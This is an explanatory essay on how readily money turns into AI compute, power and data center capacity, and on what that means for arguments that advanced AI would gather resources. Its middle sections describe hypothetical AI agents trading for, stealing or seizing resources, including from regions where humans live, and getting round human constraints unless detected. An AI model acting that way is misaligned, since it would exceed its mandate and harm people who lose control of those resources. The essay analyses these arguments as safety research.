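# How readily money converts into compute, energy and physical capacity

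## How money becomes running computers

Artificial intelligence runs on computation, or compute, which comes from specialized chips that draw electricity in purpose-built data centers. Companies normally get more compute by paying for it. How well this works also matters to AI safety, because people who argue that an advanced AI system would try to gather resources often treat money, energy and computing power as interchangeable. Conversion frictions are obstacles that make turning money into usable capacity slower, more expensive, smaller in scale or forbidden. These frictions affect buyers unevenly. Someone with a credit card can often rent one chip the same day, while a company with thirty billion dollars to spend may wait years for a data center campus.

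### The chain from payment to compute

Most AI work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and the usual reference chip is the H100 from Nvidia, the market leader. Analysts count Nvidia's newer models in "H100-equivalents". Each of these chips has a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Advanced packaging joins the two on one base, nearly always with CoWoS, a process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, assumes that the manufacturer finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the complete chip ships, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before shipment.

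A shortage of any one component limits how many AI chips can be made. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on output, so a buyer who outbid the makers of other chips for logic wafers would have gained little.

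Finished chips are installed in servers, and the servers in racks, with switches and cables that let thousands of GPUs work on one job. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid has to run through metal plates on the chips and carry the heat to chillers outdoors. Old server rooms are therefore rarely suitable. The site also needs a grid connection, its own power plant, or both, and an operator with staff to run the machines and replace failed parts. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a typical US site, including the chips, costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment.

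Nvidia (2026) says in a quarterly report that its customers need "land, power, shell, and capital" in addition to its products (the shell is the bare building), and warns that expanding these takes years.

Many of the steps overlap. A company can order chips while contractors pour concrete, so the lead time, measured from a firm order or application to delivery or operation, depends on the longest sequence of steps that must happen one after another. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) calculate the lead time for a gas-fired plant. They assume that the turbine takes 36 months to arrive and that construction takes about 40 months, 30 percent of which cannot start without the turbine. The total is 36 + 0.3 × 40 = 48 months. Paying builders to speed up the other 70 percent would not shorten this, because that work can already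 be finished before the turbine arrives.

Some parts with long delivery times account for little of a data center's cost. The brokerage Bernstein estimates in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* that generators and turbines make up about 6 percent of the cost of a large AI data center, and transformers about 5 percent. Paying double for transformers would add only about 5 percent to the total, but the developer would still have to find a supplier with transformers to deliver.

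### Existing capacity and new capacity

An AI company can buy compute by renting existing GPUs or by ordering servers and building a data center for them. If it outbids a film studio for a thousand rented GPUs when none are idle, it gets the compute within hours, but the studio has less and the world's total is unchanged. Building takes much longer and may increase the total. Evidence about one way of buying compute is therefore weak evidence about the other.

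Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put deliveries to date at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, and the number has grown since. Some contracts allow new customers to outbid current ones for this existing stock. Nvidia has promised to rent capacity from selected cloud companies, typically for six years, but they may stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers better terms. Such a switch gives existing GPUs to a different user without adding any, although Nvidia's promise helps the cloud companies expand.

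Some purchases add less new capacity than they appear to. While a chip line is sold out, a buyer who gets more of its output leaves less for other buyers. Builders also reuse existing assets to finish new projects faster. xAI built its Colossus cluster in Memphis, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. BOND, an investment firm, notes that the cluster is in a former Electrolux factory, so xAI didn't have to build the shell.

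Fungibility is how readily one resource can be exchanged for another or take its place. An hour on one H100 is close to fungible with an hour on the next, at least for a small job, but a thousand H100s scattered over a dozen sites are a poor substitute for a thousand on one fast network, and spare electricity in Texas is of little use to a data center in Virginia. Liquidity is how quickly, and in what quantity, something can be bought without moving its price much. A market that is liquid for ten GPUs may be illiquid for ten thousand. Supply elasticity is how strongly output responds to price. It is lower in the short run, when factories, power plants and transmission lines are fixed and higher bids mainly decide who gets their output, than in the long run, when firms can build new ones.

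Four quantities can be used to compare routes as different as a cloud account and a new power station: how much capacity a buyer can get, how soon, at what premium over the ordinary price, and which buyers can get it. These trade off against one another. Newkirk and colleagues value an idle H100 at $2.40 an hour, the going rental rate, because an owner with no better use for it could rent it out. At that rate, the owner of 100,000 chips that wait a year for electricity forgoes about $2.1 billion. That figure overstates the loss for a buyer who can delay the chip order until the power is nearly ready, but it explains why firms pay very high prices for electricity that comes early.

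Nvidia believes that many AI cloud companies and model makers have the demand but lack the credit to sign long infrastructure contracts. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's lease and power payments on a campus in Ohio, up to $105 billion. A buyer without such a guarantor might not get a contract even at the same prices.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and chips

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy and equals one megawatt sustained for an hour. Seattle uses around 9 million MWh a year, which over 8,760 hours is an average of about 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW). Utilities charge large customers a fee for the capacity they reserve and a price for each unit of energy. Transformers, turbines and grid connections have to carry the peak, so they are sized in megawatts.

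Newkirk and colleagues' model gives a design load of about 131 MW for 100,000 H100-class GPUs. The chips sit in 12,500 servers of eight, each drawing at most 8.5 kilowatts, for a total of 106 MW. Cooling on the hottest days and a 5 percent reserve account for the rest. During training, the servers draw less, about 91 MW on average. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for switches and other equipment outside the servers and then 40 percent for cooling and losses, which would bring the same servers to about 170 MW. Its percentages come partly from a newer Nvidia system. The 131 MW figure is approximate, but it is accurate enough to distinguish a connection that a local substation might manage from one that needs its own power station.

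Electricity costs little compared with the hardware. Running one GPU for one hour (a GPU-hour) uses roughly 0.9 kilowatt-hours at the server. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch's cost model, that comes to about 8 cents, compared with the $2.40 rent. A buyer can therefore afford nearly any electricity price but may still lack a power line with enough capacity.

### One purchase at four sizes

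The table follows a buyer through four orders. Its loads scale the 131 MW figure up or down, and newer chips draw more apiece.

| Order | Design load | Steps the buyer must pass | Step that usually takes longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | about 1.3 kW | Account, payment, a free chip | Approval of the account or the wait for a free chip: minutes to days |
| 1,000 GPUs | about 1.3 MW | A rental contract; or a server order, a room with power and cooling, a network, installation and staff | If bought, delivery of the servers: three to six months |
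| 100,000 GPUs | about 131 MW | Finance, chip supply, site, permits, building, cooling, power connection, operator | Power connection: often two and a half to five years |
| 1 GW campus | 1,000 MW | All of the above, plus new generation and grid works, and chips reserved far ahead | New power supply: two to seven years, depending mostly on equipment |

Someone who needs a single GPU can rent one that is already installed and running, so they only have to complete the paperwork and hope one is available. Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time for renting at about zero years, and notes that Google Cloud took reservations as little as six hours to three days ahead.

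A buyer who wants 1,000 GPUs can rent or buy them. Renting is still quicker, because cloud companies often rent out hundreds or low thousands for weeks or months. The drugmaker Eli Lilly instead bought a cluster of 1,016 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Nvidia says assembly took four months, and Buntz (2026), in *Eli Lilly's LillyPod supercomputer goes live with 1,016 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, dates the launch to February 2026. The four months may not include the wait for the servers. *Extended Lead Times and a Worsening Memory Crisis*, a market update from the hardware reseller Vipera, lists waits of 14 to 26 weeks for comparable machines. A reseller has an interest in making customers hurry, but the range fits the half year or so that Epoch gives for direct purchases of GPUs. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) of the market researcher IDC report that buyers have since begun to order further ahead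 because they fear shortages and price rises. A 1.3 MW load is small enough that a company with a large campus may already have the power to spare.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs 131 MW, which no ordinary building can spare, so the server order is no longer the slowest step. Epoch's essay estimates one to two years for a data center of this class and treats Colossus, built in 122 days, as an exception. Sources closer to the electricity business give longer times and a different cause, the wait for grid power. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, puts the shell at 18 to 24 months in most US markets and cites the property firm JLL for an average national wait for power of four years. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, estimate 18 to 36 months for construction and 5 to 10 years for the grid side. Newkirk and colleagues use two and a half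 to five years depending on the state, but they take those times from the records of power plants waiting to connect, which may not match the wait for a customer. These estimates are rough, but they all suggest that in most places the building will be ready before the grid is. A developer who finishes in a year or two has presumably found a site with power available or brought generators.

A gigawatt campus usually needs new generation and transmission, because few sites have that much to spare. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch counts from when satellite images or permits show work on the land, which leaves out the time the developer spent beforehand securing land, permits and power. The range therefore understates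 the full wait, even though it looks no longer than the grid wait for a site an eighth of the size. The faster sites also tend to supply their own power. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with a cost of about $32 billion and a planned construction time of around two years, was to start on gas generation at the site and connect to the grid later. Gas plants also involve a wait. Epoch allows two to three years for a very large power plant, while Newkirk and colleagues cite turbine waitlists of four to seven years.

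Buyers at this scale also have to order chips in advance. At the ratio above, one gigawatt would power about 760,000 H100-class GPUs, and TSMC produced one to two million H100s in all of 2024. Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026 to cover future demand. Costs are growing too. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a cost of $47 billion per gigawatt for sites with Nvidia's newest systems, about $32 billion of it for the racks.

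Despite these obstacles, the record for computing power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But Epoch's essay estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, though it could be as low as four months. According to the essay, a single buyer seeking roughly $300 billion of compute would probably exhaust the capacity of existing chip factories. The longest step would then be building a new factory, which takes four to five years.

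## The view that a capable agent can turn any resource into any other

The best-known arguments that an advanced AI would gather resources predate the current shortages of chips and turbines. They concern machines far more capable than any that existed at the time, and they depend heavily on the assumption, mostly left implicit, that such a machine could put almost any resource to almost any use.

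### Resources that help with almost any goal

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. A drive in this sense is a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Computation and physical action use all four, so more of them helps with almost any goal.

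Omohundro's standard example, given in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot built only to win chess games. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so he expects it to try to get more of both. If others hold these resources, it might trade for them or steal them. It would also prefer to get them early, to use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them first.

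Omohundro adds a "resource balance principle", under which an agent should shift resources between uses until one more unit would add the same amount to its expected success in each. The rule is simplest to follow when shifting costs nothing. Suppose the robot owns a warehouse but needs processors, and would lose 30 percent of the value in selling one and buying the other. The swap is worthwhile only if processors are worth at least 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as much to it per dollar as the warehouse.

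Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used "instrumental convergence" to name the general claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with nearly everything. He is more explicit than Omohundro about conversion. He says the value of a resource depends on its possible uses, which depend on the available technology. He argues that with mature technology, an agent could process time, space, matter and free energy to serve almost any goal, such as by making them into living things, computers that run its own mind faster, or backups and defenses.

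Bostrom also expects acquiring more resources to become much easier. Once an agent can build a self-replicating spacecraft, it needs only one successful launch, because the copies can gather further resources. More resources would then be worth having even if each addition helped only slightly. His extreme case is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to count them again, since each check makes it slightly more certain that there are 32. Bostrom assumes here that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent.

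### A formal model

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models these arguments mathematically. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and the action it takes determines which resources it gets back. Halting is always possible and requires no resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it chooses the feasible plan that maximizes that sum.

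The interesting case is a region whose state the agent doesn't care about, such as (for an indifferent machine) the one where humans live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when the agent would leave it alone. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that gives back all the resources put into it and at some point yields new ones. Their second theorem compares the best result the agent can reach without that region, *u*, with a better plan for the other regions that needs more resources. Every optimal plan will extract resources from the neglected region if three conditions hold:

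- the region offers a cheap lunch that uses only resources the better plan leaves free;
- the resources gained there are the ones the better plan needs, at each time step when it needs them;
- the better plan achieves more than *u*.

A third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, but by at most Δ. Such an agent still extracts the resources if the better plan achieves more than *u* + Δ.

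The definitions treat resources as distinct items in a set and do not make one exchangeable for another. To represent technology, Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest adding actions that replace some resources with others, which the agent can take only if it holds the resources that stand for the necessary machines and techniques. Whoever applies the model therefore decides which conversions exist and how long they take. This choice matters most for the theorem's second condition, which requires the right resources at the right time. If the region yields oil and the better plan needs chips, the theorem applies only when the plan includes a way to turn oil into chips.

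The definition of a cheap lunch is also narrower than it seems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which return the energy used to make them. But the formal definition requires every action to return its inputs by the next time step, and a panel does that only if one step is long enough for it to generate that energy. A purchase never meets the definition, because the money leaves the pool. An agent can still buy things in the model, but only as part of its plan for the other regions.

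Their worked example, the Bit Universe, assumes perfect conversion. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn any bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to flip any other bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose regions A and B hold three bits each, the bits in A are all 0s, and the agent cares only about A. If it leaves B alone, it can score at most 1, by burning one bit in A to flip another. If it burns all of B, it can flip every bit in A and score 3.

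Worse conversion reduces what the agent gains by burning B. If two units of energy from B are needed to do the work of one in A, the best score using B falls to 2, but the agent still burns B. If energy from B can't be used in A at all, the agent has no reason to burn it. A moderate conversion loss can also matter when something else protects B. If the agent loses 1.5 points for disturbing B, perfect conversion leaves it with 1.5, which beats the 1 it would get by leaving B alone. With the two-for-one loss it would end up with 0.5, so it leaves B alone.

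Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their model simple and acknowledge that its agent is close to omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on, and that the model deals only crudely with rivals. They still think it implausible that a powerful agent would decide Earth's resources weren't worth taking, and cite the roughly 10 million joules of sunlight that reach each square meter of land in a day. That is about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an H100 for three hours if all of it reached the server as electricity. They are probably right that a very advanced agent could make good use of this sunlight. But the figure counts energy before conversion, and an agent without solar panels, chips or a building to house the chips could do little with it.

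### The argument in premises

With the conversion step written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For almost any goal, an agent could achieve it better, or more surely, with more of certain inputs, such as computing power.
2. *The conversion premise:* the agent can turn whatever resources it is able to get into those inputs, in the amounts and by the time its plans require.
3. Getting and converting the resources costs the agent less than the extra inputs are worth to it.
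4. The agent is capable enough to see this and act on it, and nothing in its goals tells against doing so.
5. Therefore the agent will try to acquire resources of almost any kind, far beyond its immediate needs.

Without the premise that any resource can be turned into any other, it follows only that the agent would seek the particular inputs it lacked. It would have no reason to collect things it couldn't use or trade. An agent short of memory chips would try to get them, and might ignore farmland.

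Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, states the premise while setting out the argument he means to attack. He writes that energy seems useful without limit if its owner can trade any surplus for money or other useful goods, and then trade those for whatever is needed. He finds this intuitive but doubts that it leads to extreme acquisition, since a moderate amount is often enough. For example, a person who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

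One reply to Sharadin, drawn from Bostrom's paperclip agent, is that a little uncertainty nearly always remains and more resources could reduce it. Because the benefit is so small, this reply works only if the extra resources cost almost nothing. High conversion costs therefore support Sharadin's view, at least for modest goals. They matter much less for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, because it can use every additional ton of steel.

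The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the cost premise for a different reason. He writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he isn't likely to try to become one because the money is worth less to him than the time it would take. A resource can therefore be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow also modeled an agent with random desires and found no general bias toward acquiring resources, though he did find one toward choices that leave more choices open later. A commenter objected that his models contain no actions that resemble gathering resources and spending them afterwards, and Gallow replied that he didn't know which way the biases would go in the commenter's own example. A preference for keeping choices open is closer to a preference for resources when those resources are easier to convert. Money keeps many choices open because it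 buys many things, while a stock of specialized transformers keeps few open.

### Bostrom's qualification

Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition applies to a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals, that also has mature technology. Later summaries tend to drop these limits. Agents that can't easily acquire resources, or easily convert generic physical resources into useful infrastructure, may often find that investing what they have in getting more isn't worthwhile. Bostrom says the same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power, since a latecomer may find everything within reach already taken. Elsewhere in the paper, he counts obtaining a technology, learning to use it and integrating it with existing systems as part of the effort it requires.

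Bostrom's point about latecomers to space colonization also applies on a much smaller scale. A newcomer to AI chips, however rich, would have to outbid the few designers that already buy most of the advanced packaging and memory, or wait for new factories. Bostrom's strongest conclusion requires mature technology and a world without rivals. Today's AI systems have neither, so it doesn't yet apply to them.

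### The present-day version

A defender of the argument can answer that an agent doesn't need mature technology to begin, because it can already convert resources through markets. Money buys compute and labor, and hired labor lets a software agent get physical work done without a body. Money also buys whole companies, with their staff, supplier contracts, permits and credit history. Omohundro's chess robot already relies on markets when it hires tutors.

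Money also reduces the number of conversions an agent has to master. Among ten kinds of resources there are 10 × 9 = 90 direct conversions. If the agent sells for money and buys with it, ten kinds of sale and ten kinds of purchase cover them all. The agent doesn't need to know how to make a turbine, as long as it can find a seller and pay. This is the strongest form of the argument for the near term, because people make each of these kinds of transaction every day. It depends on the agent being able to earn or steal money, which is a question about agents' measured abilities, and on sellers being willing to deal with it or with someone acting for it.

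Bostrom's claim and this one describe different processes, though both make resources look interchangeable. Bostrom's agent transforms matter and energy into computers, while today's buyer exchanges money for a computer that somebody else gives up. Exchange requires a willing seller and something to sell. A thief doesn't need the seller's consent, but still can't take chips that nobody has made. An agent that grows rich enough to want more than the existing stock needs somebody to transform resources into more computers, which can happen only as fast as factories and power companies can manage.

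The two claims therefore need different evidence. Whether a mature technology could turn almost any matter and energy into useful machines depends on physics and engineering, such as how much energy a process needs and whether machines can make all of their own parts. A four-year wait for a grid connection in Virginia has almost no bearing on that claim. The present-day claim depends on prices, delivery times, contract terms and sellers' willingness to deal, and the possibility of self-replicating spacecraft does not support it. The answer can also differ with scale, as it does between renting one GPU and renting a hundred thousand.

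Researchers use growth models of automated industry to estimate how quickly an agent starting now could reach mature technology. Until the agent has better means of its own, it has to buy laboratories, chips and power from the same suppliers as everyone else, or take them from someone who has bought them.

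## The view that bottlenecks bind whatever the buyer can pay

Those suppliers can sell an agent only what they have. People who doubt that money or intelligence converts freely into physical capacity start from the scarcest input, because a plan that needs ten things stalls when one is missing. Some are economists who model how inputs combine, and others study how slowly people, organizations and physical processes respond to a new technology.

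### Inputs that work only together

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful. Chips, electricity and cooling are close to the extreme case, in which each chip needs a fixed amount of the other two and nothing else will do. The smallest input then sets the output:

usable compute = min(chips, chips the power can run, chips the building can cool)

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s in a building that can cool all of them, but its power connection can run only 40,000. The smallest of these three limits sets its usable compute, so 40,000 chips run and 60,000 sit idle. If it buys 50,000 more chips, 40,000 will still run and 110,000 will sit idle.

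Power, however, has become extremely valuable to this company. It would pay many times the usual price for electricity, because electricity costs so little compared with a chip's rent.

The formula therefore shows only that spending more on *chips* adds nothing. Each additional chip's worth of electricity would add one working chip, until all 100,000 were running. The conclusion that the bottleneck binds whatever the buyer can pay also requires that the supply of the scarce input barely respond to price. If power companies could supply electricity for the other 60,000 chips next month at triple the price, the chips would still need electricity, but the shortage would soon be over.

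### When inputs can partly replace each other

Real operators have some room for maneuver. They can run each chip at lower power, or replace old chips with models that do more work per watt, so money spent on chips can do some of the work of extra electricity. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that buyers choose when the inputs' relative price changes by one percent. A standard production function with this parameter, giving chips (C) and the number of chips the power can run (P) equal weight, is

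Y = (½C^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches zero, this function becomes the minimum formula. When σ is very large, the inputs can replace each other freely and output is their simple average. The table applies the function to the company with power for 40,000 chips and gives usable compute as a number of chips running at full power. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption.

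| σ | With 100,000 chips | With 200,000 chips | With unlimited chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.3 | 51,300 | 53,300 | 53,800 |
| 0.5 | 57,100 | 66,700 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 63,200 | 89,400 | No limit |
| Very large | 70,000 | 120,000 | No limit |

Doubling the number of chips raises usable compute by only 4 percent at σ = 0.3, but by 41 percent at σ = 1. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits compute to a level that no amount of the other input can raise, although that limit may be well above the current level. When σ is 1 or higher, there is no such limit, and a rich enough buyer can make up for any shortage of power with more chips.

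For chips and power, the true value is probably low this year, because the chips already installed need a fixed amount of power, and higher over several years, as buyers replace those chips.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists use the same function to ask how much AI could raise total output. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of an economics journal, illustrates it with a car that has only some parts fit for 300 miles an hour. He adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so these may hold back growth however fast AI improves. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies the idea to AI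 itself, arguing that the hardest problems determine how transformative it can be.

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI as a continuation of automation. They found that bottlenecks could hold growth back, but growth could still explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops the bottleneck argument furthest. In its model, machines and people are interchangeable within a task, but the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3.

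They first consider what would happen if AI became infinitely good at some of the tasks. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, output grows by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is below 1, the exponent ρ is negative, so an infinite quantity raised to it becomes zero. The perfected tasks therefore drop out of the sum, and only the remaining tasks determine total output.

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, or 2 percent at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work that could be done remotely makes up a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 19 percent (their draft rounds this down to 18). Even if machines became infinitely good at 95 percent of all tasks, output at the same σ would rise to only 3.6 times its current level.

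These results depend heavily on σ. For cognitive work, the gain rises from 19 percent at σ = 0.3 to 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75, and has no limit at 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, treats this dependence as a main objection to the bottleneck case. It adds that the one-time gains could be massive even if regulation or a preference for human service kept large parts of the economy unautomated. The formula supports this, since output would rise twentyfold before reaching its ceiling if 95 percent of tasks were perfected and σ were 0.5.

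Jones and Tonetti defend their low value of σ with two kinds of evidence. The first is studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital, which nearly always find an elasticity below 1. One survey of this literature argues for an average of 0.3, and newer estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper bounds on σ because the figures include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. The second is the share of income paid for computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although chips hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If substitution were easy, firms would have replaced other inputs with such a cheap one, and its share would have grown.

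This is good evidence that cheap computing has not replaced everything else. But it covers the whole US economy over decades, and it doesn't measure how easily chips and megawatts can substitute for each other at a single site.

In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which speeds up automation. If AI follows historical patterns, growth in their March 2026 draft reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The figures have changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted an earlier version in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040. In July, Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits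 to Economic Growth*, cited 13 percent growth in 2040 for the fastest scenario, but argued that 30 percent or more was more likely because automation would come sooner.

So even in the economists' own model, bottlenecks end once machines can do every essential task. The dispute is largely about when that will happen.

The model also concerns total output, and a single buyer faces a looser limit. A company short of power can buy a site with power from a rival. The model's limit applies in full to a single buyer only when that buyer wants a large share of the total supply, or when nobody can transfer the scarce input, as with a permit valid for one address.

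*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) draws another consequence from the argument, one that matters for AI safety. If a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, a bad actor can do great harm by breaking a single link. Jones gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system. Similarly, an agent needs every input to build a chip factory but can stop a factory by removing just one.

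### What intelligence cannot speed up

Even a very intelligent agent may not find a way around a missing input. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and has reason to think highly of what AI can do. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He still expects it to meet "real physical and practical limits". An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that lacks some other input may likewise gain little from more intelligence. He proposes measuring the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

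Amodei lists five things that limit these returns. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for earlier results. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behavior of governments, slow changes that would work technically. Finally, physical laws set a minimum energy for erasing each bit of information.

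For a data center, the speed of the outside world and human constraints matter most. Even a brilliant project manager who orders the transformer on the first day and makes no mistakes in the permit application has to wait for the factory and the zoning board. Unlike the rest of the list, human constraints depend partly on the agent's willingness to respect them. Amodei assumes an AI that does not want to break laws or harm people. Human constraints would hold back an agent without such scruples only as far as other people could detect and prevent what it did.

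Amodei expects other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first, but expects intelligence to find more and more ways around them over time, for example by designing experiments that no longer need live animals. He also thinks intelligence is the scarce input in some fields. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further, and doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks.

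That objection counts against claims about the distant future, but less so against a claim about the next two years, because the agent would need time to find a way around the bottleneck and then build whatever that required.

### The pace of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" (examined in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*) that the main bottleneck is in society and that AI's transformative effects will take decades. Narayanan's slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separate the stages between an invention and its effects. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early users try these out, and eventually people and organizations adapt how they work. A better model speeds up only the start of this sequence.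 Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories, which required reorganizing the factories as well as a new source of power.

Real-world testing slows development too. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra gives the examples of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents. Developers have to release these systems to find out how they fail, then wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects. A developer with a larger budget can put more cars on the road but still can't make people trust them by a given date.

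Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument even to AI that improves itself. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, and that they should. A lab could double a model's abilities without changing who may sign a lease or connect a building to the grid.

Their argument is strongest for plans that need many people to change what they do. It is weaker for an agent that wants computing power for itself, because renting a thousand GPUs requires no change in society. Such an agent would use markets and institutions that already work, and would face slow ones only when it needed something not yet available, such as a new transmission line.

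### What the view predicts

If bottlenecks bind at any price, prices of the scarce inputs should rise while quantities barely move. Suppose turbine prices double and deliveries grow by 5 percent over the next two years. The supply elasticity is 5/100 = 0.05, which supports the view. If deliveries instead grow by 60 percent, the elasticity is 0.6, and higher prices are clearly increasing the supply of turbines. A rising price alone is weak evidence for the view, because prices also rise when supply grows quickly but demand grows faster.

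If this view is right, buyers should also have money they can't spend. Unspent funds are ambiguous evidence, because a company may have found no project worth the cost. Finished chips sitting idle for lack of electricity are better evidence, because the owner has already paid for them.

Finally, if the view is right, a bigger budget should not shorten delays. Two developers who apply for the same kind of grid connection in the same place should wait about equally long, even if one offers twice as much. If the one offering more gets connected years earlier and others wait longer as a result, that developer has paid to get past a bottleneck that still binds the market. But if nobody else waits longer, the spending has created new capacity, and the view is wrong about that input.

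The results of all these tests depend on the period considered. A five-year shortage that ends when a new factory opens would support the view for buyers who need the capacity within those five years, and count against it for buyers who can wait.

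## The view that frictions delay conversion but do not stop it

Some researchers accept that shortages can last for years but expect them to end once AI can do physical work. They argue that scarce labor and slow institutions cause most of today's limits. A turbine maker with a full order book could build another factory, but it would need machinists, engineers and construction crews, and so would the firms that supply its castings and machine tools. These companies have to hire workers away from other employers or pay to train new ones, whereas factories could produce robots that did the same work.

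In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that the US consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of its investment on replacing worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be free to staff them. He considers raw materials a much weaker limit. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its costs would do little to slow growth.

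Institutional delays are partly a labor problem too. Engineers carry out grid studies and officials read permit applications, and AI could do much of this work. But some delays, such as public comment periods, are deliberate, and only governments can shorten them.

### From better-directed workers to robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar present as a "rough research note", divides the change into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and advising each person in real time. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots build more robots and more factories. In the third, nanotechnology, microscopic machines build almost anything that physics allows.

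Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning would triple output, which is roughly the gap between top firms and average ones. Office workers displaced by AI could double the manual workforce by joining it. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 12, which they round down.

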